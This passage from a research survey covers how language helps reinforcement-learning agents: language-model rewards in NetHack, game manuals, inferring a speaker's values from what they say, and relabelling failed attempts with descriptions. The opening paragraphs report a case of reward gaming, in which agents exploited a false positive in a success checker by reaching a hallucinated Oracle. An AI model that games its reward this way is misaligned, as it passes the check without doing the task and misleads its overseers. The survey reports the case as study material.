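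The error was a false positive in the task's own reward. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, because they didn't survive long enough or learn the necessary sequence of actions. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", since neither reward led to the behaviour on its own. Making the language reward potential-based wouldn't rule out the behaviour because, by the shaping theorem, this preserves the best policy for the original reward, even when that policy exploits an error.

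An agent trained with a slightly reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle instead. When the researchers changed the checker so that success during hallucinations didn't count, agents trained with the original prompt also found the real Oracle, but less often than they had found the false one.

### Learning the reward during play

Motif's initial dataset required a billion steps of play by agents that already had a usable reward. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by labelling messages while the agent learns. Its system, ONI, sends new messages to a language model with 8 billion parameters, which marks each as helpful or unhelpful. A classifier learns from these labels and supplies the reward. The language model labelled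 at most about 0.04 per cent of observations, yet the agent matched Motif on every task except the Oracle.

A plain lookup table of labelled messages did almost as well as the classifier, because the same messages recur often early in NetHack. With only 1 per cent of the labels, the lookup table did much worse, but the classifier did not.

The ONI paper also tested a simplified version of ELLM that compares messages with the goal word by word. This version came close to ONI on the standard tasks. But an agent trained with it to "collect gold but do not kill monsters" behaved almost identically to one trained to do the reverse, because the two instructions share most of their words, whereas ONI's agents concentrated on gold or combat as instructed.

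These methods all depend on messages that show whether things are going well. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) used Motif as a baseline in an environment where the right action depends on a goal that the language model couldn't see, so picking up an object might be progress or a waste of time. The reward model predicted the language model's preferences with 50.2 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, and the agent learned nothing from its bonus.

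### Manuals and rules

The language models in ELLM and Motif draw on what they learned about games in general. A manual contains facts about one game, such as which doors a key opens. These facts hold regardless of the agent's goal, so the agent has to work out which actions follow from them.

Branavan and colleagues had earlier trained a program on Windows troubleshooting guides. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014), they used the official manual of the strategy game *Civilization II* as a strategy guide for a program that simulated 500 continuations of the game at each step to judge its options. The manual has 2,083 sentences, averaging about 17 words each. Because the rules of *Civilization II* never change, a program can also discover them by playing, so a high win rate alone wouldn't show that it had used the text.

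In *RTFM*, Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019) designed a game that rules out this explanation. The program generates new rules and a document that describes them. The agent receives a goal, the document and its view of the game, and must combine all three to win. Memorised rules are useless in a new game, so success there is evidence that the agent reads the document. Their network handled rules it had not seen in training and did better than standard ways of combining text and images. It had to be trained on easier versions of the game before it could learn the more complex ones, which require several steps of reasoning.

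Messenger, introduced in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), also withholds any prior link between the words and the symbols on the screen. The agent must learn from reward alone which symbol is the "dog" in the manual. *Entity Divider with Language Grounding in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how its network, EMMA, does this. A pretrained text encoder, which stays fixed, converts each description *j* into a key *k<sub>j</sub>* and a value *v<sub>j</sub>*. Each symbol *e* has a query *q<sub>e</sub>*, and the network represents the symbol by a weighted average of the descriptions. In simplified form,

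$$x_e = \sum_j a_{ej}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ej} = \frac{\exp(q_e \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{i} \exp(q_e \cdot k_i)}$$

The policy then receives a grid in which each symbol carries information from the manual. If the manual describes the dog as an enemy, that information appears at the dog's position.

A network could find some of these links by counting which words and symbols tend to appear together. Such counts were no help for six of the entities, including the dog, the sword and the orb. EMMA still put most of its weight on the right description for each, so it must have learned these links by playing. EMMA performed poorly in the hardest stage, where entities differ only in subtle patterns of movement.

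In *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023), Wu and colleagues use the original manuals of Atari games to set extra rewards. One language module extracts relevant information from the manual, and another uses it to decide how much extra reward each detected event in the game earns. A standard agent then trains with this reward and never receives the text. The manual can therefore help only with events that the program can detect, and misreading it causes errors in the reward.

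With current models, it is easier to put the rules in the prompt. *TextAtari* (2025) does this with Atari manuals summarised in at most 300 tokens. A language model may already know a famous game, so the clearest test of whether the text matters is to train the same agent with and without it. *Gym-V* (2026) reports this comparison. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where a wrong move can be irreversible, agents improved steadily with the rules and hardly at all without them. The rules also helped in FrozenLake and 2048. In Minesweeper, agents did better without the rules, possibly because the numbers on the board give enough feedback and the text distracts from them or encourages too much caution.

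Reading can sometimes replace much of the practice an agent would need. In SPRING, GPT-4 is given a paper about Crafter and then chooses the actions, without reinforcement learning. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a score of 27.3 for SPRING. Two methods that train an agent with advice from a language model scored 13.2 and 14.3 after a million steps, and needed five million to reach 27.7 and 26.8. GPT-4 is much larger than the model that gave the advice, so the text accounts for only part of SPRING's result.

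If there is no manual, a language model can write one. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) compares its successful and failed games and revises a rulebook that it uses in later games. In Minesweeper, its rulebook came to include the rule that each number is the count of mines in the neighbouring cells, including the diagonal ones.

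## Inferring what a speaker values from what they say

Two people with identical kitchens can want different things from a robot. The robot has to learn each owner's values, and much of the evidence is in what the owner says. "A chipped mug is worse than a slow job" expresses a value directly. "Take the mug with the thick rim" only names an action, but if a thin-rimmed mug was closer, the robot can guess that the speaker worries about breakage. Researchers use both kinds of sentence to infer a reward function that should also apply to objects the owner hasn't mentioned, such as wine glasses.

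MacGlashan, Fu and their colleagues also inferred rewards from language, but each of their rewards captured the goal of a single command. The unknown here is a set of weights that the speaker applies to every task. Most studies assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s,a) = w^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

Here φ lists the features of an action, such as whether it chips something and how long it takes, and *w* contains the value the speaker places on each. The agent starts with a probability distribution over *w* and updates it after every utterance *u* by Bayes' rule:

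$$P(w \mid u) \propto P(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

The difficult part is *P*(*u* | *w*), the probability that a person with these values would say this sentence.

### Sentiment towards features

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, simplified the problem by reducing each remark to its sentiment ζ and the features **f** that it is about. A standard program scores the sentiment from the words. The model treats this score as a noisy measurement of how much the speaker values those features, which makes learning a linear regression:

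$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{f}^{\top} w,\ \sigma^2\big)$$

The content of **f** depends on the type of remark:

- "Good job" evaluates what the learner has just done, so **f** counts the features of that trajectory.
- "Top left would have been better" points to a different action, so **f** counts the features of that action.
- "I think yellow is bad" describes a feature, so **f** contains only that feature.

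Suppose a learner collects two pink squares and one blue circle and hears "Good job", with a sentiment of +10. With the researchers' settings, the estimated value of pink squares rises from 0 to 11.6 and that of blue circles to 5.8, because the learner can't tell which objects earned the praise. The teacher then adds "blue circles are bad", with a sentiment of −10. The estimate for blue circles falls to −9.6. The estimate for pink squares rises to 19, even though the teacher didn't mention them, because they must now account for the earlier praise.

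To find out how people teach, Sumers and colleagues paired 208 participants as teachers and learners. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes without seeing what they were worth. The teacher, who could see the values, then sent the learner chat messages. Teachers evaluated the learner's behaviour in 63 per cent of rounds, described features in 34 per cent and named a better action in only 6 per cent. They tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. They may have rarely named better actions because the best combination of shapes was hard to put into words.

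The researchers then recruited 148 new teachers and paired each with one of three programs. The first used the regression as described. The second added two assumptions taken from the philosopher Paul Grice, that a remark without clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", is meant positively, and that features the teacher doesn't mention are probably not worth pursuing. The third was a small neural network trained on the earlier games to predict the teacher's values from the message and the learner's behaviour.

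| Learner | Average score, as a percentage of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Regression | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Regression with assumptions about speakers | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The two added assumptions brought the program close to the human learners, even though the humans had the advantage of seeing their score after every round. The network handled negative descriptions like "yellow is bad" poorly because teachers rarely used them. It did better than the plain regression when it learned from remarks by many different teachers, which suggests that individual teachers' habits misled the network.

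### Why these words and not others

The assumption about unmentioned features is a shortcut for pragmatic inference, which means interpreting a sentence by asking why the speaker chose it over the alternatives. Cognitive scientists formalise this in the Rational Speech Acts framework, which has three parts:

$$P_{L_0}(w \mid u) \propto \mathcal{L}(u, w)$$

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, U(u, w)\big)$$

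$$P_{L_1}(w \mid u) = \frac{P_{S_1}(u \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P_{S_1}(u \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

The literal listener *L*<sub>0</sub> uses a dictionary 𝓛 to rule out every state of the world in which the sentence is false. The speaker *S*<sub>1</sub> prefers sentences with high utility *U*, and β sets how consistently it chooses them. Usually the utility is ln *P*<sub>L<sub>0</sub></sub>(*w* | *u*), so the speaker tries to make the literal listener believe the truth. The pragmatic listener *L*<sub>1</sub> infers the state that would have led such a speaker to say the sentence. The sum over all states *w*′ makes the listener's probabilities add up to 1.

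"Some of the mugs are chipped" is literally true even if all of them are, so a literal listener who thinks it equally likely that all or only some are chipped stays at 50 per cent. But a speaker who had seen that all the mugs were chipped would probably have said "all". With β at 1, such a speaker says "some" only a third of the time, while a speaker who has seen a mixture always does. The pragmatic listener is therefore 75 per cent sure that some of the mugs are intact. With β at 3, this rises to 90 per cent.

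### The mushroom guide

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) applied this framework to rewards. Their speaker tries to make the listener choose well, instead of trying to inform them as precisely as possible. The setting is a mushroom-picking trip on which a guide gives a tourist one piece of advice. The guide knows what each feature is worth:

| Green | Red | Blue | Spotted | Solid | Striped |
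|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | −2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and pattern. For example, a spotted red one is worth 1 and a striped blue one is worth −3. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "green is +2". A literal tourist follows an instruction if that mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the tourist treats all other features as unknown and usually picks the mushroom that seems best.

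Suppose the first patch has a spotted red, a solid red and a striped blue mushroom, and every later patch has a solid green, a striped red and a solid blue one. The instruction earns 1 in the first patch. In a later patch it is useless, and a random pick earns (2 − 1 − 2)/3, or −0.33 on average. "Green is +2" doesn't help in the first patch, where a random pick earns −0.67, but in a later patch the tourist almost always takes the green mushroom and earns 1.98 on average. The guide's utility combines the two:

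$$U(u \mid w, s, H) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}$$

The horizon *H* is the number of choices the tourist will make after hearing the advice. It measures how independently the tourist has to act.

| Advice | First patch | Later patch | Average over 1 choice | Over 2 choices | Over 4 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | −0.33 | **1.00** | 0.33 | 0.00 |
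| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.98 | −0.67 | **0.66** | **1.32** |

The instruction is best for one choice, and the description of green is best for two or more. In the full model, the guide doesn't know what the later patches contain and averages over all 84 possible combinations of three mushrooms. Instructions are still better at short horizons and descriptions at long ones. Instructions become more useful as patches get bigger, because a single feature is then less likely to pick out the best mushroom.

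A pragmatic tourist can learn from an instruction even when the named mushroom is gone. For simplicity, suppose the tourist knows that every other weight is zero but doesn't know whether spots are worth +1 or −1. The guide considers only the first patch and can name one of its three mushrooms. With β at 3, a guide who likes spots names the spotted red one 91 per cent of the time, and a guide who dislikes them names it 2 per cent of the time. If the tourist initially thought both kinds of guide equally likely, the instruction makes the tourist 97 per cent sure that spots are good. In a later patch, this tourist will look for spots, while the literal tourist picks at random.

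The tourist usually doesn't know how far ahead the guide is thinking, so Sumers and colleagues also built a listener that infers the horizon along with the weights:

$$P_{L_1}(w \mid s, u) \propto \sum_{H} P_{S_1}(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(w)$$

An instruction suggests that the guide is thinking about the present patch, so this listener draws narrow conclusions from it, whereas a description suggests that the guide is thinking about later patches too.

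### How real guides chose

To test the model, the researchers recruited 119 people to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, who would visit the visible patch and then zero, one or three unknown ones. The guides chose an instruction or a description from menus for each tourist, producing 2,772 pieces of advice. As predicted, they preferred instructions for tourists who would visit only the visible patch and descriptions for the rest.

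The next table shows how well different listeners would do with this advice. The first column of numbers gives the average reward in a random later patch, where picking at random earns 0 and perfect knowledge earns 1.75. The second gives the regret of learners who start with the advice and then learn by trial and error. Regret is the reward they lose over 25 choices compared with always picking the best mushroom.

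| Listener | Reward in later patches | Regret over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes 1 choice | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes 4 choices | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Interpreting one sentence pragmatically therefore provides a little over half of the reward that perfect knowledge would. Most of the reduction in regret comes from having any advice at all, and pragmatic inference adds a smaller part. Its benefit depends heavily on the type of sentence. Compared with the literal listener, the pragmatic listener that infers the horizon gained 0.42 per later choice from instructions but lost 0.07 from descriptions.

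### Free text about flights

Real speakers make up their own sentences, and many of these are partly instruction and partly description. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) collected such sentences for *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. In their game, one player had hidden preferences over eight features of flights, such as price, airline and number of stops. In each of six rounds, both players saw three new flights, and the second player had to book the one the first player preferred. The second player could ask for a description of that flight, but earned more by guessing correctly without help. The first player therefore had a reason to give information that would also help in later rounds.

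Some wrote "i like the flight that is $64", which picks out a flight and reveals little else. Others tried to list all their preferences. Lin and colleagues model both kinds with a mixture:

$$P(u \mid \theta, \mathcal{M}) = \alpha\, A(u;\, \theta, \mathcal{M}) + (1-\alpha)\, D(u;\, \theta)$$

θ stands for the preferences and 𝓜 for the three flights on offer. The action term *A* assumes that the speaker settles on the best flight and then finds words that lead a listener to it. The description term *D* assumes that the speaker describes the preferences themselves, whatever flights are available. Two neural networks built on the language model BERT supply these probabilities, one by matching sentences to flights and the other by matching them to preferences. The researchers set α to 0.5.

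Suppose the user says "the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the most expensive. A user who likes JetBlue and a user who likes expensive flights would both choose it, so the action term gives the sentence the same probability in both cases, say 0.5. The description term gives it 0.8 if the user likes JetBlue and 0.1 if the user likes expensive flights. An equal mixture of the two terms gives 0.65 and 0.3, so a listener who started out undecided is now 68 per cent sure that the user likes JetBlue. The description term alone would make the listener 89 per cent sure. The mixture gives a lower figure because the user may have named the airline only to identify the flight.

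The full collection has 2,568 sentences from 813 games. The test measures how often the inferred preferences pick the right flight from three, over 1,000 random sets of flights:

| What the model uses | Accuracy on new flights |
|---|---|
| The chosen flight only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| The description of preferences only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Whichever of the first two does better in each round | 62.9% |

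Guessing would give 33 per cent, and a model that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest would reach 60.2. The method in the last row needs the right answers to choose between the models, so it can't be used in practice, but its score shows that the fixed mixture loses accuracy by treating every sentence as half instruction and half description. Combining instruction and description scores only 1.3 points higher than description alone, though the difference is statistically significant. Lin and colleagues tested on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had understood each other best, so ordinary conversations may be harder.

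The descriptions contribute most after one or two sentences, because people mention their strongest preferences first. Later, people tend to repeat the same few features, and the chosen flights become more useful. Each new choice provides some evidence about all eight features.

### When the model of the speaker is wrong

Pragmatic inference extracts more from a sentence by making assumptions about the speaker, and it can go wrong if these are false. In the mushroom experiment, the listeners that assumed a fixed horizon did worse than the one that inferred it, though still better than the literal listener. The loss on descriptions has a different cause. In the first patch, the true statement "spotted is +1" leads a literal tourist to the best mushroom 91 per cent of the time and earns 0.77 on average. The exaggeration "spotted is +2" raises these figures to more than 99 per cent and 0.99.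 The pragmatic listener assumes that guides care only about the tourist's reward and would therefore exaggerate, so it treats the stated numbers as approximate. The human guides almost always told the truth, so it was correct to take their numbers literally.

A speaker model is much harder to write down for unrestricted language than for a fixed menu of sentences. Language models can help, because they can estimate how probable a sentence is in a given situation. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) describes a system that prompts a language model to play a person who wants cocoa, and then one who wants noodles, and measures how probable "I'd like something sweet" is in each role. If the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.001, a listener who initially thought the two goals equally likely would be 95 per cent sure of cocoa. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative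 Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, 2024) combines such probabilities with evidence from the person's actions. In two simulated settings, its assistant was more accurate and more helpful than either GPT-4V or a system that took instructions literally, and its conclusions were close to those of human raters. The approach depends on the language model's estimates of how people talk, which may not fit a particular speaker.

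People's choices can also conflict with what they say. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 500 people to state their preferences about flights and then choose among real options. Their stated preferences didn't always match their choices, which limited how well any program could predict the choices. A program built on the assumption that people are perfectly consistent has to treat every careless choice as evidence of what they prefer.

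### Values that the evidence cannot separate

Even with a perfect model of the speaker, a listener can't always infer everything the speaker values. When the guide says "take the spotted red one" and the patch also has a solid red mushroom, the tourist can infer that the guide prefers spots to a solid pattern. But the only blue mushroom in the patch was also striped, so the tourist can't tell whether the guide dislikes blue or stripes, and the sentence gives no information about green. Statisticians call the weights on these features non-identifiable, because several values fit the data equally well. More instructions in the same patch wouldn't help, but a patch with a solid blue mushroom might, and so might a sentence that names the feature.

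Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use language for this purpose in *Masked IRL*. A person guides a robot arm that is carrying a coffee mug past a laptop, and the resulting path could reflect a wish to protect the laptop, to stay near the person or simply to move in a curve. From the instruction "stay away from the laptop", a language model works out which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the program adds random noise to the others and penalises the reward function if its output changes:

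$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}\big(1 - m_j\big)\,\Big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\Big|$$

Here *m<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if number *j* is relevant, and *s*<sup>(j)</sup> is the state with noise added to that number. A reward network that just received the instruction as an input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well as this method. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked badly when the language model chose them, because a wrong deletion permanently removes information.

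If the person says only "stay away", the words are ambiguous too, so the system gives the language model both the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks what would explain the detour. In a test with six simple preferences, the model's suggestions included the intended meaning 76.4 per cent of the time.

The method in *QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), does something similar while the robot is moving. They consider it infeasible to model how people produce free-form sentences, so they return to splitting a remark into its target and its direction. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone may also increase the distance to a puddle, and the steering alone doesn't reveal which of them mattered. One language model marks the relevant features, and another estimates how much each weight should change and how confident it is. For a single weight,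 their assumptions lead to the update

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\Delta\Phi + \mu / v}{1/p + 1/v}$$

ΔΦ is the change in the feature that the steering causes, μ is the change in weight that the words imply, and *v* is the uncertainty in μ. *p* sets how freely the weight can move, and is tiny for features that the first model classifies as irrelevant. Suppose the steering changes the distances to the cone and the puddle by 1 each, and *p* is 1 for both. Without language, both weights rise by 1. After "stay away from the cones", with μ at 2 and *v* at 0.25, the cone's weight rises by 1.8. If *p* for the puddle is 0.01 instead and the words carry no information about it, its weight rises by about 0.01. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this method reduced the error in the inferred rewards by more than 70 per cent compared with using the physical input alone or combining it with words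 in simpler ways.

A program can also tell people what it has inferred about their values and let them correct it. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into a few named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films or privacy for moral dilemmas. The program explains a person's choices in terms of these dimensions and states its estimates in sentences that the person can confirm or change. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, restricting the program to these dimensions improved its predictions of new choices. Participants' edits could improve the predictions further, and people preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes.

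*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an inferred component of someone's values can predict their comparisons well without corresponding to anything stable in the person. It recommends testing whether the component persists when the data change and whether it predicts answers to new kinds of question, and asking people if its label is right. The kitchen robot faces the same problem, because "the owner avoids chips" and "the owner likes thick rims" predict the same choices of mug but different treatment of wine glasses.

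### Language models that keep track of preferences

A chatbot that books flights has no explicit list of preference weights, so the language model itself has to infer what the user values. Qiu and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the flight game in which a simulated user never states a preference. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. Because the flights have only four features, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It reached 81 per cent accuracy on new flights after the fifth round, compared with 47 per cent for human participants. Most of the language models, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, hardly improved after the first round.

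The researchers then trained three small models on example conversations. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the right flight, and in the other it made the exact program's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds.

| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Flights | Hotels | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on right answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
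| Trained on best guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

All the training conversations were about flights, so the other two columns measure transfer. Training on best guesses may work better than training on right answers because the guesses follow from the evidence so far, whereas nobody could have worked out the right answer in the first round. With human users, the models trained on guesses did better than the exact program, which handled inconsistent choices less well. The untrained models also did well with people from the start, since most people like cheap flights, but they didn't adapt to individual users.

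Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of two of these models. The Gemma model trained on guesses agreed with the exact program's recommendation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the one trained on right answers. The researchers could read an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, and it was closer to the exact program's in the model trained on guesses. Transferring that model's estimates into the one trained on right answers improved the latter's recommendations, but not to the same level. The model trained on right answers therefore had worse estimates and made less use of them.

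In these tests, the model is asked for a recommendation in every round. In an ordinary conversation, it also has to notice that an earlier remark is relevant. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested models on requests that a user's stated preference didn't cover but the reason behind it did. The models followed preferences less well on these requests than on the original ones, which the stated preference did cover. Reminding them to consider the user's preferences helped, and several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then did better on the new requests than they had on the original ones without a reminder.

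## Learning from descriptions of what the agent did

Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to put the mug in the sink, and the robot puts it on the shelf. Describing what the robot did turns the failed attempt into a correct example of another instruction, "put the mug on the shelf". Learning from this example also helps with the original request, since both tasks require finding, gripping and lifting the mug.

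A speaker describing what the agent did only has to recognise what happened, without naming a fault as in a correction. This is usually easier than steering a robot arm or designing a reward.

### A teacher who only describes

Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, built a complete training method on this idea, without rewards or demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

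1. The agent receives a request, such as "turn right, walk to the kitchen".
2. It acts, and its actions produce a trajectory τ.
3. The teacher describes the trajectory in the same kind of language, for example "turn right, walk to the bedroom".
4. The policy trains to make the actions in τ more probable when the input is the teacher's description.

The agent in this example failed, but it learned something about "turn right" and "walk to". If a later description contains the word "kitchen", the agent can combine the three.

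To see what else the agent needs, write ℓ for a request and *s*<sub>1</sub> for the starting state. By Bayes' rule, the right behaviour for a request is

$$p^{*}(\tau \mid s_1, \ell) \;\propto\; p^{*}(\tau \mid s_1)\; p_T(\ell \mid \tau)$$

The second factor is the probability that the teacher would describe τ as ℓ, which the agent can learn by asking the teacher. The first is how often a perfect agent would produce τ, averaged over all the requests people make. The first factor matters because the teacher may give the same description to a direct walk to the kitchen and to one that circles the dining table three times on the way. The teacher doesn't criticise the detour, so the agent has to learn from another source that a perfect agent would rarely take it.

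Nguyen and colleagues start with a rough substitute, an exploratory policy *p*<sub>ω</sub> that ignores the request. For navigation, it picks random shortest paths of two to six moves. The agent draws its trajectories from a mixture of this policy and its own current one:

$$\tilde p(\tau \mid s_1, \ell) = \lambda\, p_\omega(\tau \mid s_1) + (1-\lambda)\, p_\theta(\tau \mid s_1, \ell)$$

As the agent improves, its own part of the mixture produces more trajectories close to what people ask for, so the descriptions become more relevant.

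### When the method converges

Nguyen and colleagues proved convergence for a simplified version in which the agent takes a single action and updates its policy only after collecting a large batch of descriptions. The proof assumes that the teacher describes actions exactly as people would request them, that the policy network can represent the best solution, and that training finds it. After *t* batches, the agent's average distribution over actions satisfies

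$$\Big\lVert\, p^{*}(a \mid s_1) - \frac{1}{t}\sum_{n=1}^{t} p_n(a \mid s_1) \Big\rVert_2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}} \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln |A|}{t}}$$

|*A*| is the number of possible actions. It enters only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand actions to a million merely doubles the number of batches needed for the same guarantee.

σ<sub>min</sub>, the smallest singular value of the table of probabilities *p<sub>T</sub>*(ℓ | *a*), measures how well descriptions distinguish actions. The proof requires it to be above zero. Suppose people describe moving a mug to the sink as "clear the mug away" 90 per cent of the time and "tidy up the mug" otherwise, and these proportions are reversed for the shelf. Then σ<sub>min</sub> is 0.8. At 60 per cent it is 0.2, and the same guarantee requires 16 times as many batches. At 50 per cent it is zero, because the phrases carry no information about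 where the mug went.

### Results against imitation and reinforcement learning

The experiments covered two tasks. In navigation, the agent followed English directions through photographs of real houses and had to stop within three metres of the goal. In word modification, it received a word and a request such as "replace all n with c", and had to write a regular expression (a search-and-replace pattern) that made the change. All agents started with randomly initialised networks. In the table, "responses" is the number of times the teacher gave feedback before the agent reached 30 per cent success in navigation or 85 per cent in word modification.

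| Teacher's feedback | Navigation, success | Responses | Word modification, success | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action at every step | 32.0% | 45,000 | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Description of the trajectory | 31.9% | 406,000 | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Reward for success | 20.5% | never reached | 0% | never reached |
| Reward for closeness to the goal | 11.3% | never reached | 0% | never reached |

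Learning from descriptions was nearly as successful as imitation, but took five to nine times as many responses. The reinforcement learners were less successful, even after more than a million rewards. In word modification, they didn't learn to write valid patterns.

The teachers were models trained on human-written requests, because writing 406,000 descriptions by hand would take about 3,400 hours at half a minute each. These models also had an advantage over human teachers, in that when a trajectory came close enough to the right one, they returned a request that a person had written for that task.

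### Programs that describe

The number of descriptions matters much less if a program writes them. Andrychowicz and colleagues had already relabelled failures automatically in 2017 with a method called hindsight experience replay. Their robots had goals such as moving an object to certain coordinates, so the object's final position could serve directly as the new goal.

*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) extended this to sentences. Its describer was a program that read the game's internal state. If the agent was told to go to the armour but reached a blue torch, the program stored the attempt with the instruction "Go to blue torch" and a positive reward. It also stored copies with instructions that the agent had not fulfilled, marked as failures. These copies proved necessary for learning.

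One test used the *Doom* rooms described earlier, with seven objects in a larger room. The agent reached the right object in 80 per cent of episodes, compared with 8 per cent for the same algorithm without descriptions. With two-part instructions of the form "A and B", the figures were 97 and 12 per cent. Replacing each sentence with an arbitrary code made no difference for single instructions but cut success on two-part ones to 24 per cent, because a code doesn't show that two instructions share a part. The averages come from only two training runs. In another test, the program stopped describing after the first 1 per cent of training, and the agent still learned about as well as with descriptions throughout.

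Few environments provide such a program. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trained the describer on the agent's own successes. Whenever the agent earned the reward for an instruction like "Fetch a tiny light blue ball", its final view and the instruction became a training pair. The describer began relabelling failures after 1,000 successes, when about a fifth of its descriptions were right. Without relabelling, the agent succeeded about 10 per cent of the time after 5 million steps. With relabelling, it did nearly as well as an agent given perfect descriptions, although the describer's accuracy never exceeded 78 per cent. Better descriptions produced more successes, which gave the describer more training data. The describer couldn't produce instructions such as "do not pick the red ball", because it only described single outcomes.

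### Relabelling robot attempts from video

Pretrained vision-language models can describe a robot's behaviour without needing its internal state or earlier successes. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) describes earlier work in which Xiao and colleagues used thousands of human descriptions to tune a model that picked the best label from a list. The paper's own method has a vision-language model write labels freely. The prompt determines which aspect of the behaviour the model describes, so one trajectory can illustrate several instructions.

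Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabel failures while a vision-language-action model is still training. They use GRPO with groups of eight attempts at one instruction. If all eight fail, their rewards don't differ and the robot learns nothing. When fewer than 80 per cent of the attempts succeed, the system therefore does the following:

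1. It picks one failed attempt and gives a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene.
2. The model writes an instruction that fits what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the robot didn't touch anything.
3. The model watches all eight attempts and scores each against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure.
4. The policy trains on the original instruction with its original rewards and on the new instruction with the new ones.

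Step 4 needs a correction because the robot produced the movements in response to a different instruction. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all actions so far. Even if every ratio were 0.94, their product after 400 actions would be about 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, so most of the data would have almost no effect on training. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current action, which introduces a small bias but keeps training stable.

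The tests used familiar LIBERO scenes with new instructions, the setting in which earlier policies often ignored the instructions. The method needed 6 training steps to reach the level that ordinary GRPO reached after about 30. Adding progress scores from Robometer helped less, probably because the robot rarely made progress on the requested task. On a real robot arm, the success rate for putting a green container in a bowl rose from 0 to 56 per cent within 160 attempts, compared with 22 per cent for GRPO.

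At first, the real robot often grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction was. Relabelling such an attempt as "pick up the tape" gives the policy a second instruction for the same scene, which most robot datasets lack. A control experiment suggests that the match between words and behaviour matters. The method reached 94 per cent success on the task "close the microwave", but success fell to zero when Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts and kept the rewards the same.

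### Relabelling for language-model agents

Agents that browse websites or call software tools also produce many failed attempts that would have fulfilled a different request. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the user's price limit. The comparison is sound, so it can serve as a training example for a request without that limit.

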